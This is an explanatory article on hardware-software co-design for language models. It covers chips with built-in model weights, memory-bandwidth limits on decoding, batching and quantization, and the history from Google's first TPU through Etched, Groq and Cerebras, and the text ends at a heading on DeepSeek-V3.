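# Hardware-software co-design and whether AI models will be built into chips

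## What is fixed and what can be changed in an AI system

Hardware-software co-design is the practice of designing a program and the machine that runs it together, so that each suits the other. In artificial intelligence, the program is a model, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the machine is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that models need. Most of these processors can run many different models, including those of competing companies. Since 2024, several companies have built or planned less general chips. In February 2026, the start-up Taalas announced one, the HC1, with a single language model built into its circuits. Such chips are meant to run models faster and at lower cost, but nobody can later change what the maker fixed. How much that matters depends on which parts of an AI system people usually change and how they change them.

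### Weights and architecture

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text about as long as a word or part of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

A model's architecture and weights define the calculation. The architecture specifies the layers, their sizes and the operations that connect them. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. Two models with the same architecture can answer quite differently because their weights differ. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and about 8 billion weights.

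Nearly all language models in use are variants of one architecture, the transformer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes it as a stack of identical layers, each containing an attention part and a feed-forward network. Attention relates the current token to the tokens before it. The feed-forward network processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights.

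Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs text through the model (15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 family) and repeatedly makes small adjustments to every weight to improve the model's predictions. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the weights are frozen during inference, so the processor reads them for every answer but never changes them. Building the weights into a circuit is conceivable only because they stay fixed at this stage.

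The weights do change over the life of a product, though. Developers retrain their models, fix faults and release successors, and as long as the weights are a file, they can update a model by loading a different file. Developers can also change a model's behaviour more cheaply by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the fixed model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

### Why nobody can edit a finished chip

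A chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries billions of microscopic electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wiring that joins them into circuits. TechSpot's *How CPUs are Designed, Part 3* explains that manufacturers form the transistors first, in the silicon itself, and then add the wiring on top.

To shape each layer of a chip, a machine projects light through a photomask, a stencil with that layer's pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating chemically, and the resulting pattern determines where the factory removes or adds material. *How microchips are made*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds these machines, reports that making a chip involves up to 100 layers and hundreds of steps, and takes up to four months from design to mass production.

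Each set of photomasks works for only one chip design. According to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, a design for a 5-nanometre process (the figure names a generation of manufacturing technology) needs a dozen or so masks for the finest layers and a few dozen more for the rest. A full set is a large one-off cost. In 2016 the chief technology officer of the chip company AMD estimated it at about $2 million at 28 nanometres and $8–10 million at 7, according to lecture slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis. Those estimates are ten years old, so they show only the direction of change. SemiAnalysis adds that mask costs have risen much faster than the price of silicon wafers, so a new design must sell more units to recover its costs.

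The wires in a finished chip are buried under other wires. Engineers looking for a fault can use an ion beam to cut or join a few of them on a single sample, but nobody can do that to millions of wires in every chip of a shipment. Changing the circuit therefore requires new masks and new chips. If only the wiring changes, the maker can produce the new chips with the same transistor masks and replace only the masks for some of the metal layers, which saves time and money.

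A chip whose circuit can't be changed can still run many programs, because part of the circuit is memory. Each memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the rest of the circuit acts on what the cells contain. AI processors keep most of a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. They also have some SRAM, rewritable memory on the processor itself, which is even faster but takes up much more space per bit. Mask ROM is a much older kind of memory and far more compact than SRAM. Its contents are part of the pattern that the photomasks print, so nobody can change them after the chip is made.

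### Sixteen gigabytes for every token

The argument for giving up rewritable memory depends on how a language model generates text. In prefill, the first of inference's two phases, the processor works through the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it reads from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast this phase runs.

The second phase, decode, produces the answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the processor has to generate them one at a time. For each token, it fetches all the weights from memory and uses each of them once. It also reads the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, which grows with the length of the text. The cache saves the processor from reprocessing the entire conversation at every step.

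Llama 3.1 8B makes the sum easy. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes (GB). The H200, a widely used processor from the American company NVIDIA, has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second according to NVIDIA, which means that 4,800 GB can pass from memory to processor each second. Then:

16 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second = 1/300 of a second per token

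A single user therefore gets at most about 300 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the arithmetic units are idle about 99.5% of the time. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion operations in all, and Lenovo Press lists the H200 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, the calculation takes about 16 millionths of a second, while fetching the weights takes more than 3,300 millionths.

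Long texts slow generation further. According to Patel and Singh, the KV cache of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model takes about half a gigabyte for a 4,000-token text and 17.2 GB for a 128,000-token text, making it larger than the model itself. The H200 would have to read both the model and the cache for every token, which would lower its maximum speed to roughly 145 tokens a second.

Real systems run slower than their memory bandwidth would allow, sometimes much slower. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size on four NVIDIA processors, one request at a time. With a short text, the L4, which has a bandwidth of 300 GB a second, ran Llama at 78% of the speed that its memory would allow. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but reached only 30% of its limit, so it was just over four times as fast as the L4. Chen suspected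 that the H100 finished each small piece of work quickly and then had to wait for the host computer to issue the next instruction. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence of instructions and had the chip replay it. On one of the other two models, this made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which fits the explanation but closes only part of the gap.

Chen used standard open-source code, and better-tuned software comes closer to the ceiling. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports about 230 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, based on NVIDIA's own data. If that run used 16-bit weights, it reached three quarters of the ceiling.

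Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh cite measurements on an older generation of chips in which fetching 64 bits from separate memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

### Spreading the cost and shrinking it

Companies that serve language models have found ways around the problem without permanently building any part of the model into the chip, and a chip with built-in weights has to compete with those methods.

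The most important is batching. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, the processor can fetch each weight once and use it for all hundred before fetching the next. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a technical guide, gives the minimum time for one step, in which every user receives one token:

step time = (number of users × KV cache per user + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

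The KV cache is multiplied by the number of users in a batch because each user has a different text and therefore a separate cache. The users share only the weights.

For Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, with 4,000 tokens of text per user, the formula gives a single user about 290 tokens a second. With 100 users, each gets about 69 and the chip delivers about 6,900 in total, so the cost per token falls to about 1/24 of the single-user cost. Beyond that, adding users raises the total much more slowly. At 230 users, the caches and weights nearly fill the chip's 141 GB of memory, each user gets 34 tokens a second, and the total is only about 7,900. Almost all the memory traffic is then KV cache.

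The same logic holds for much larger models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies it to Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA processors. The weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. In theory, adding users raises the rack's output until about 870 people are using it at once with prompts of 8,000 tokens, or 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens. After fitting its calculation to real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the systems achieved only about 30% of their nominal bandwidth. That figure also includes the effect of the time processors in a rack spend exchanging data.

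Batching weakens the cost argument for weight-fixed chips. A provider with many simultaneous users already spends little per answer on fetching weights, so it has less to save by building them into the wiring. The speed argument still stands, because batching makes the model slower for each user.

Quantization instead shrinks the weights by storing each one in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks from 16 GB to 4 GB, and the H200's ceiling for a single user rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Patel and Singh report that established methods reach 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. The actual speedup depends on the software. When Chen ran a 7-billion-weight model on the L4, a token took 62 milliseconds at 16 bits, and 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds with three different 4-bit software packages. Only the last came near the fourfold speedup expected from weights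 a quarter of the size.

Another method, speculative decoding, gets more than one token from each reading of the weights. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions give about a threefold gain during decode.

Developers can also change the architecture, which is where co-design proper begins. Attention consists of many parallel heads, and in early transformers each head kept its own entries in the KV cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share one set of entries, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size. Patel and Singh regard this and similar changes as decisions about memory bandwidth more than about modelling, which seems fair, since sharing slightly reduces quality and is meant to reduce memory traffic. Another such architecture is a mixture of experts, in which each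 token uses only a small part of the weights. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and applies 12.9 billion of them to any one token. This reduces how much data must be read from memory for a single user, but all the weights must still be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

### From programmable to frozen

AI chips differ in how much of the model their makers fix in advance. Most designs fit one of three positions on this scale.

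| | Fixed at manufacture | Still loadable | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmable accelerator** | Arithmetic units, memory, supported number formats | Any architecture and any weights that fit in memory | A new file, and sometimes new software |
| **Architecture-fixed chip** | The above, plus circuits that suit one model architecture | New weights for that architecture | A new file if the architecture is the same, a new chip if it is not |
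| **Weight-fixed chip** | The above, plus the weights of one model | The user's text and its KV cache; adapters, if the design has room for them | New photomasks and a new chip |

Programmable accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, can run models that suit their hardware poorly, but less efficiently. A chip without circuits for 4-bit arithmetic gains less from a 4-bit model, and every chip has a fixed ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth that suits some models better than others. Developers therefore design their models to suit the chips.

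A model with a different architecture may not run at all on an architecture-fixed chip. Patel and Singh name the start-up Etched among the companies that design chips specifically for transformers. How restrictive such a chip is depends on how narrowly its designers define "transformer". Transformers differ in how their attention heads share the KV cache, in the number and size of their layers, and in whether they use a mixture of experts. A chip that supports all these variants gives up little flexibility as long as developers keep using transformers, but a chip built for one exact layout ties its owner to the developers who use that layout. In both cases the weights are still stored in a file, so developers can retrain a model or fix faults in it as before.

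If a model's weights are fixed in a chip, they can't be replaced by loading a new file. The chip still needs some rewritable memory because the KV cache changes with every token, and designers can include more. Taalas's co-founder Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that users of the HC1 can set the size of the context window and add LoRA adapters, but the model's 8 billion weights stay fixed. He also claims that Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months, which would be fast for a chip but much slower than loading a file.

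### What depends on the answer

An important open question is whether frontier models, meaning the most capable models available at a given date, will move along this scale within a few years. One reason to build their weights into chips is that the weights are already frozen during inference. Another is that the memory that holds them is getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson calculate that a gigabyte of HBM cost about 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while ordinary memory became cheaper over much the same period. One obstacle is size, since Kimi K2.6 has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model on the HC1. Another is that a software update cannot replace an outdated model that is built into a chip. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for co-design by researchers from universities and chip companies, that AI evolves over months and hardware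 over years.

Building frontier models into chips could change who holds AI processing power. Large providers already have an advantage because they batch requests, so each reading of the weights serves many users. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that someone who wanted to run a large model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times what a big provider charges. A chip that never has to fetch its weights would remove much of that advantage, which might help small operators. But somebody would have to pay for the photomasks and sell enough chips to recover the money, and somebody would have to own the weights built into them, which would probably still favour a few large companies.

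Building a model into a chip could also make it harder for the developer to correct or withdraw the model. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on its own programmable accelerators can stop serving it within minutes and load a repaired version when it has one. If the weights are in the wiring, any repair has to fit into an adapter or into software around the chip, and the developer may have no way to reach chips that belong to customers. Openly published weights already pose part of this problem, since nobody can recall the copies. But their users can replace a faulty file with a better one, while the owner of a weight-fixed chip would have to buy another chip.

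## 2015 to 2023: processors built for neural networks

Google began using its first processor for neural networks in 2015. Faster chips have long since replaced it, but it and other designs of the next eight years showed that a chip made for neural networks could be worth its cost. The first arguments about how closely engineers should tie a model to the hardware it runs on also date from this period.

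### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing special hardware in 2006 but concluded that they didn't need it, because the company's data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few programs that would benefit. They changed their minds in 2013, when they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech recognition networks. The company started an urgent project to build a chip for inference alone, bought GPUs for training, and had its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in use within 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and compares it with its competitors.

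A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A conventional processor repeatedly reads numbers from memory on the chip and writes results back, which takes much more energy than the arithmetic. The TPU avoids most of these reads and writes by using a systolic array, a 256-by-256 grid of small multipliers that data moves through in regular pulses.

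The chip first loads one weight into each cell of the grid. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right with each clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip therefore reads an input once and uses it 256 times, once in each column. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million ticks a second, the peak speed is about 92 trillion operations a second. Engineers had known the principle since about 1980, but according to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), no earlier processor based on it had succeeded commercially.

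One chip can hold so many multipliers because they work with 8-bit whole numbers. Training at that time needed more precise numbers, but 8 bits were usually enough for inference. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the savings are larger for addition.

The designers gained more room by leaving out the large amount of circuitry that general-purpose processors use to anticipate what a program will need. That circuitry keeps recently used data close by in caches, predicts which branch the program will take and starts instructions out of order. The TPU also relies on a host computer to send its instructions, of which there are about a dozen kinds. Control circuits occupy 2% of the chip.

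These omissions also made the TPU's timing predictable, which turned out to matter more than Google had expected. Anticipating upcoming work raises a processor's average speed but does little for its slowest answers, which were the ones Google's developers cared about. For one network, they required 99 of every 100 answers to arrive within about 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the conventional processors had to work on small batches and ran at about 40% of their top speed, while the TPU ran at 80% of its top speed.

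In their main comparison, Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU against Intel's Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, which Google had in the same data centres. They used six networks from Google's products, representing 95% of the company's neural-network inference. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the Haswell and 29 times as much as the K80, or 34 and 16 times as much when the host computer's power is included.

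The TPU's speedup varied widely between networks. One image network ran 71 times as fast as on the Haswell, but one LSTM, which reads text or speech one step at a time, ran only 1.2 times as fast, no better than on the K80. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the CPU, which used floating-point arithmetic. When the team adapted one network to 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six had improved that much, the TPU's advantage per watt would have fallen from 41 to 83 times, depending on the method of averaging, to between 12 and 24 times. The authors deserve credit for publishing this figure, since all but one of them had worked on the chip.

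Even a factor of 12 was unusually large, and smaller transistors can't explain it. Google's TPU used the same 28-nanometre technology as the K80, while Intel's Haswell used 22-nanometre technology, which has smaller transistors. *Defying Moore*, a later modelling study, found that smaller transistors help AI chips less than engineers traditionally assumed. In its model, going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes work such as running language models at most 2.9 times faster, compared with the conventional expectation of eight times, partly because smaller transistors don't speed up separate memory.

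Memory also limited the TPU. The chip could fetch only 34 GB of weights a second, so it needed about 1,350 multiplications per byte of weights to keep the grid busy. LSTMs and the simplest networks, called multilayer perceptrons, made up 90% of the TPUs' work but did only 64 to 200 multiplications per byte. On these networks, the grid was active only about a tenth of the time, largely because the chip was waiting for weights. The team estimated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance.

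The TPU was still a programmable accelerator. It kept weights in 8 GB of rewritable memory, enough for several models at once, and developers could write for it in TensorFlow, the same software they used for GPUs. But the fixed size of its grid suited some networks better than others. One of the LSTMs had layers of 600 by 600 weights, which the chip had to divide into nine tiles, taking 18 microseconds. A grid of 512 by 512 would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long. The total would rise to 32 microseconds because much of the bigger grid would be empty. A developer who chose 512 or 768 instead of 600 would have filled the original grid exactly.

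Academic chip designers were concentrating on a kind of network that made up only 5% of Google's workload. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Google's six test networks did not include a transformer, an architecture that other Google researchers introduced in June 2017, the same month that Jouppi and colleagues presented the TPU. A processor that could run only the networks of 2013 would soon have been useless, and the team listed flexibility among the reasons for the TPU's success.

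### The hardware lottery

If chips suit some networks better than others, they may also influence which networks researchers invent. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that hardware had influenced research in this way throughout the history of computing. The title refers to cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that runs badly on existing machines never gets a proper test, so it looks like a bad idea.

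Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method of training, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. Convolutional networks date from 1982. But the field did not accept deep neural networks as promising until about three decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which were poor at multiplying large matrices. A few groups did build special chips. Jouppi and colleagues mention 25 workstations that ran speech recognition from 1995, with custom processors that made inference 25 times as fast as on an ordinary workstation. But general-purpose processors improved so quickly that custom designs rarely repaid their cost, and they had no mass market.

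The breakthrough came from GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and film graphics. Hooker compares two experiments on the same image-recognition task. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another group did the task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

She warned that chips such as the TPU would make the problem worse. She put the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million and its development time at two to three years, and cited an estimate that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for models that already have customers. Her example is the capsule network, which was meant to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks recognise objects. Two other researchers had found in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

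This evidence shows convincingly that neural networks needed better hardware, but less clearly that hardware was what held them back for so long. They also needed data, and Jouppi and colleagues credit the revival to large data sets as well as to computers. The capsule network example shows only that an unusual idea was hard to test, and the idea might have failed on any chip. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

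Others have questioned how much harm the hardware lottery does. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that algorithms also influence hardware, since researchers can create a market for hardware that is not yet common by writing algorithms for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, as GPUs did for deep learning. But it also warns, as Hooker does, that the field may neglect alternatives to the transformer.

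The best reply to Hooker begins with her own concession that matrix multiplication is safe to build into a chip, because almost every neural network uses it. The first TPU's designers planned for perceptrons, LSTMs and convolutional networks, but its successors also ran transformers, so building the chip around matrix multiplication did not stop a new architecture from taking over.

Hooker's supporters can answer that the transformer took over partly because it suited such chips. During training, it can process all the words of a text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order, which leaves a parallel processor underused. This is a fair point, but we can't test it against history, because nobody spent as much on chips that favoured LSTMs. The defence of specialisation works for a chip that fixes only matrix multiplication, but much less well for one that fixes a particular arrangement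 of layers. A company with thousands of chips of the second kind would have a strong reason to make its next model fit them. The 2026 roadmap by Chen and colleagues still describes chip designers as optimising future hardware for present-day models.

### Mortal computation

Hooker also observed that the algorithm and the machine are inseparable in a human mind, since nobody moves from one brain to another. In late 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, proposed building some computers the same way. He called the idea mortal computation and presented it in a paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, and in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

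Computer engineers normally separate software from hardware, so that the same program gives the same results on any suitable machine. This requires precisely made digital circuits that use a lot of energy. Analogue circuits represent numbers with physical quantities such as voltages and can use far less energy, but no two of them behave exactly alike. Hinton proposed accepting these differences and letting each machine learn with its own circuits. In an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm he had invested in, he said that this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. VentureBeat (2022) reported that his example in the keynote was a toaster that would cost about a dollar, have something like GPT-3 inside and be able to hold a conversation. He did not expect such machines to replace digital computers for jobs like keeping bank accounts.

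The obstacle to using irregular analogue circuits as neural networks is training. Backpropagation runs an input forward through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. That calculation requires knowing exactly how every artificial neuron responds, which nobody does for an irregular analogue circuit.

Hinton's alternative uses two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data, such as corrupted images. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its neurons respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the rule by which a layer estimates the probability that an input is real:

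p(real) = σ(y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ² − θ)

The y values are the outputs of the layer's neurons, θ is a threshold for that layer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the squared outputs add up to much more than θ, the probability is close to 1. No layer needs information from later layers, so training doesn't require an exact model of the machine's circuits. However, according to the same paper, the method had still not matched backpropagation in May 2026.

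The drawback of the scheme is that what one machine learns is useless on another, because the weights only work with the quirks of the circuit they were trained on. When the device fails, its knowledge is lost. A manufacturer couldn't train one toaster and copy the result to a billion others, and would have to train each of them separately. A new machine could be trained to imitate an old one's outputs, but Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this process slow and painful.

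A weight-fixed chip is in most respects the opposite of Hinton's mortal computer, though both join a model to a piece of hardware. The developer trains the model on ordinary digital processors and then has the finished weights printed into any number of identical chips. If one breaks, the others still work and the developer still has the file, so in Hinton's terms the knowledge is immortal. Nobody can copy a mortal computer, but it can keep learning, which a weight-fixed chip cannot do. Hinton hoped to save energy by doing the arithmetic with analogue circuits, whereas weight-fixed chips save it by not having to fetch the weights.

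Other researchers have developed the idea more theoretically. *Mortal Computation* (2023) turns it into a formal framework for machines modelled on living things. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) points out that Hinton's description can be read in two ways. He may mean an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know, in which case someone who measured the device completely could presumably copy the computation. Or he may mean a process that depends on the physical hardware in a way no ordinary program does.

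Hinton soon came to think that digital machines had the greater advantage. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data, then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes, which mortal computers can't do. By May 2023 he was arguing that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

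### Image networks in read-only memory

Circuit researchers were meanwhile working on the more practical idea of building trained weights into a chip. They were designing for small devices, where fetching weights from a separate memory chip uses too much energy. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work as background to its own design for language models.

Researchers stored the weights in read-only memory and multiplied and added within or right beside the memory array. Each memory cell needs only one transistor. In the analogue versions, electrical signals from the cells in a column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a number. The digital versions read out exact bits and add them with ordinary logic, which is more reliable but takes more space. One digital design, published in 2025, used 12 square millimetres to hold all the weights of ResNet-56,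 an image-recognition network with fewer than a million weights.

Designers knew from the start that permanent weights would limit what a chip could do, so two designs from 2022, YOLoC and Hidden-ROM, combined read-only memory with a smaller amount of rewritable SRAM. In YOLoC, the SRAM held an additional branch of the network, which developers could retrain for a new visual task while the main weights stayed fixed. LoRA adapters work similarly in language models.

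Image networks were easier to fit on a chip, but keeping their weights in place would speed them up less. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in an image. Jouppi and colleagues' figures imply that one of Google's convolutional networks used each weight about 360 times per input, while the multilayer perceptrons used each weight once. A language model decoding for a single user is like the perceptrons in this respect, so it would gain much more from weights that never have to move.

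Language models were mainly too large for the technique. Zhang and colleagues estimate that LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon at 14 nanometres. That looks too high given the densities they list. At the density of the ResNet-56 design, which used old 65-nanometre technology, 7 billion 4-bit weights would fill about 575 square centimetres. At 14 nanometres they would fill about 27, if area shrinks with the square of the feature size, as the paper assumes elsewhere. But even 27 square centimetres is four times the area of the Haswell, already a very large chip, and far too much for a cheap portable device.

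Analogue memory could have reduced the area, since one analogue design stored about eight times as many bits per square millimetre as the ResNet-56 chip on the same generation of technology. But analogue circuits make small errors, and Zhang and colleagues report that language models tolerate them much less well than image networks do. Language models also need room for a KV cache, which image networks don't have. From 2025 on, designs that put a language model's weights in the wiring, such as BitROM, had to deal with these problems.

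## 2024 and 2025: chips for one architecture and models shaped to fit chips

In 2023 it was still impractical to build a language model's weights into a chip's wiring, but designing a chip for a single architecture looked feasible. Nearly every leading model was a transformer, so a chip that ran only transformers could still load almost any model a customer wanted. The Californian start-up Etched set out to build such a chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead shaped a model around the chips it already had.

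### Etched's transformer chip

Etched announced its Sohu chip on 25 June 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2024). In the announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, the company wrote that Sohu would run only transformers. It couldn't run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, or convolutional networks and LSTMs, which were among the networks Google had designed its first TPU for.

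Like Google with its first TPU, Etched saved space by leaving out most of the control circuits, which a transformer hardly needs because it repeats the same few operations in a predictable order. Etched planned to fill the freed space with more arithmetic circuits, and it used NVIDIA's H100 to show how much space there was. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total takes about 10,000 transistors. The H100 has 528 units for multiplying matrices, with 512 of these circuits in each:

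528 × 512 × 10,000 = 2.7 billion transistors

The whole chip has 80 billion transistors, so only about 3% of them multiply matrices. That figure overstates what a specialised chip can gain, because much of the other 97% is on-chip memory and connections to other chips, which a transformer chip also needs. Etched also expected Sohu to keep its arithmetic circuits busy over 90% of the time, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

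According to Etched, a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. TechPowerUp gives 25,000 for a server with eight NVIDIA H100s and 43,000 for one with eight B200s, NVIDIA's next generation, which was not yet on sale. The comparison used 8-bit weights, prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128 tokens.

The figure of 500,000 tokens a second is a total for all users, and it almost certainly includes the tokens in their prompts. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, so each of the eight chips would have to perform nearly 9 quadrillion operations a second, more than four times the H100's maximum at 8 bits. If Etched had counted only answer tokens, the chips would have needed 17 times that speed, because they would also have had to process 16 prompt tokens for each answer token. If the total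 does include prompt tokens, the server would produce about 29,000 answer tokens a second.

A test with so many prompt tokens suits a chip that is strong in arithmetic, because arithmetic limits prefill, while memory limits decode. Etched defended the choice with an example in which a processor reads one user's 2,048-token prompt and, in the same pass, generates the next token for 127 other users. The pass requires 304 trillion operations and 212 GB of data from memory. By the time an H200 had fetched the data, it would have done only about a seventh of the arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would shorten the pass.

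The calculation is sound for long prompts and short answers. But within months of the announcement, developers began releasing reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. Ma and Patterson list these models among the trends that make memory a bigger problem, since nearly all the extra tokens are generated during decode.

### From Sohu to a more general chip

Etched (2026) announced a working chip two years later, on 30 June 2026, along with more than $1 billion in signed contracts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, manufactured it. The chip ran Llama and the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, but it also ran Mamba, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. Etched had written in 2024 that its chips would be useless if state-space models replaced transformers.

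Etched had evidently changed its plan. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a pivot to accelerators that support various architectures. StorageReview says the purpose is to let customers keep the same machines as architectures change. Some press reports did not reflect the change. In October 2026, Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* still described a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers.

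The new system gets its claimed advantage from electrical and memory design. According to Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), the arithmetic circuits run at less than half the usual voltage. The energy used each time a circuit switches grows with roughly the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. Heat limits how much arithmetic a chip can do, so a chip can run more circuits if each one produces less heat. For decode, fast links join the HBM and SRAM of many chips into one shared pool. These features would help any model that multiplies large matrices, whatever its architecture.

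Outsiders can't yet check how well it works. Etched (2026) announced in August that it had shipped its first rack to Jane Street, a trading firm, which said it was pleased with early results. Jane Street had also led the latest $700 million investment in Etched, so it is not neutral. Etched claims more than 80% of peak arithmetic speed on mixture-of-experts models with a trillion weights, but its announcements give no figures in tokens per second. *Jane Street Leads Etched's $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026) cautions that the company's technical case is not an independent benchmark. It also reports that Etched says it no longer uses the original etched-in design. Nobody has publicly tested the 500,000 figure, which described a different chip from the one Etched now delivers.

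### Groq and Cerebras: all the weights in SRAM

Two older American companies, Groq and Cerebras, had specialised the memory instead of the arithmetic. Their chips remained programmable but kept a model's weights in on-chip SRAM rather than HBM.

SRAM is fast because it sits among the arithmetic circuits, which can read it through thousands of short wires at the same time. Data from HBM has to enter through connections along the edge of the processor, which has room for a limited number of them. Ma and Patterson list 2,048 data pins for a stack of HBM4, the newest generation. Together, the pins carry about 2 TB a second.

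The difference is clearest for a single user. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Groq's system at 241 tokens a second on Llama 2 70B, according to CryptoSlate. A server with eight H100s could not exceed about 190 with 16-bit weights, even if it used all its memory bandwidth.

The drawback is that SRAM takes a lot of silicon. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold one bit. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model needs about 3.4 trillion transistors for storage alone, as many as 42 H100s contain. Groq's first chip holds about 230 megabytes, so the model's weights fill about 300 of them, and users' KV caches need more. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of processors. Its 2024 version holds 44 GB, so the same model needs two wafers. An operator needs a lot of users for one model to keep all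 this silicon busy.

Ma and Patterson think the approach was plausible when the two companies were founded, about a decade ago. Language models then outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory.

More recent designs use SRAM only for the work that benefits most. In December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which runs prefill on Amazon's existing Trainium3 chip and decode on a new chip with SRAM. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's own figures for its model Ergo: just over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Holding one model still takes a group of the new chips, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). NVIDIA, whose processors depend on HBM, also reached an agreement with Groq.

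Much of the silicon in an SRAM design is there so that the chip can load another model. Mask ROM needs one transistor per cell instead of six, so an owner who never needs to change the weights could get about the same speed from a fixed-weight chip with much less silicon.

### DeepSeek-V3: a model designed around its chips

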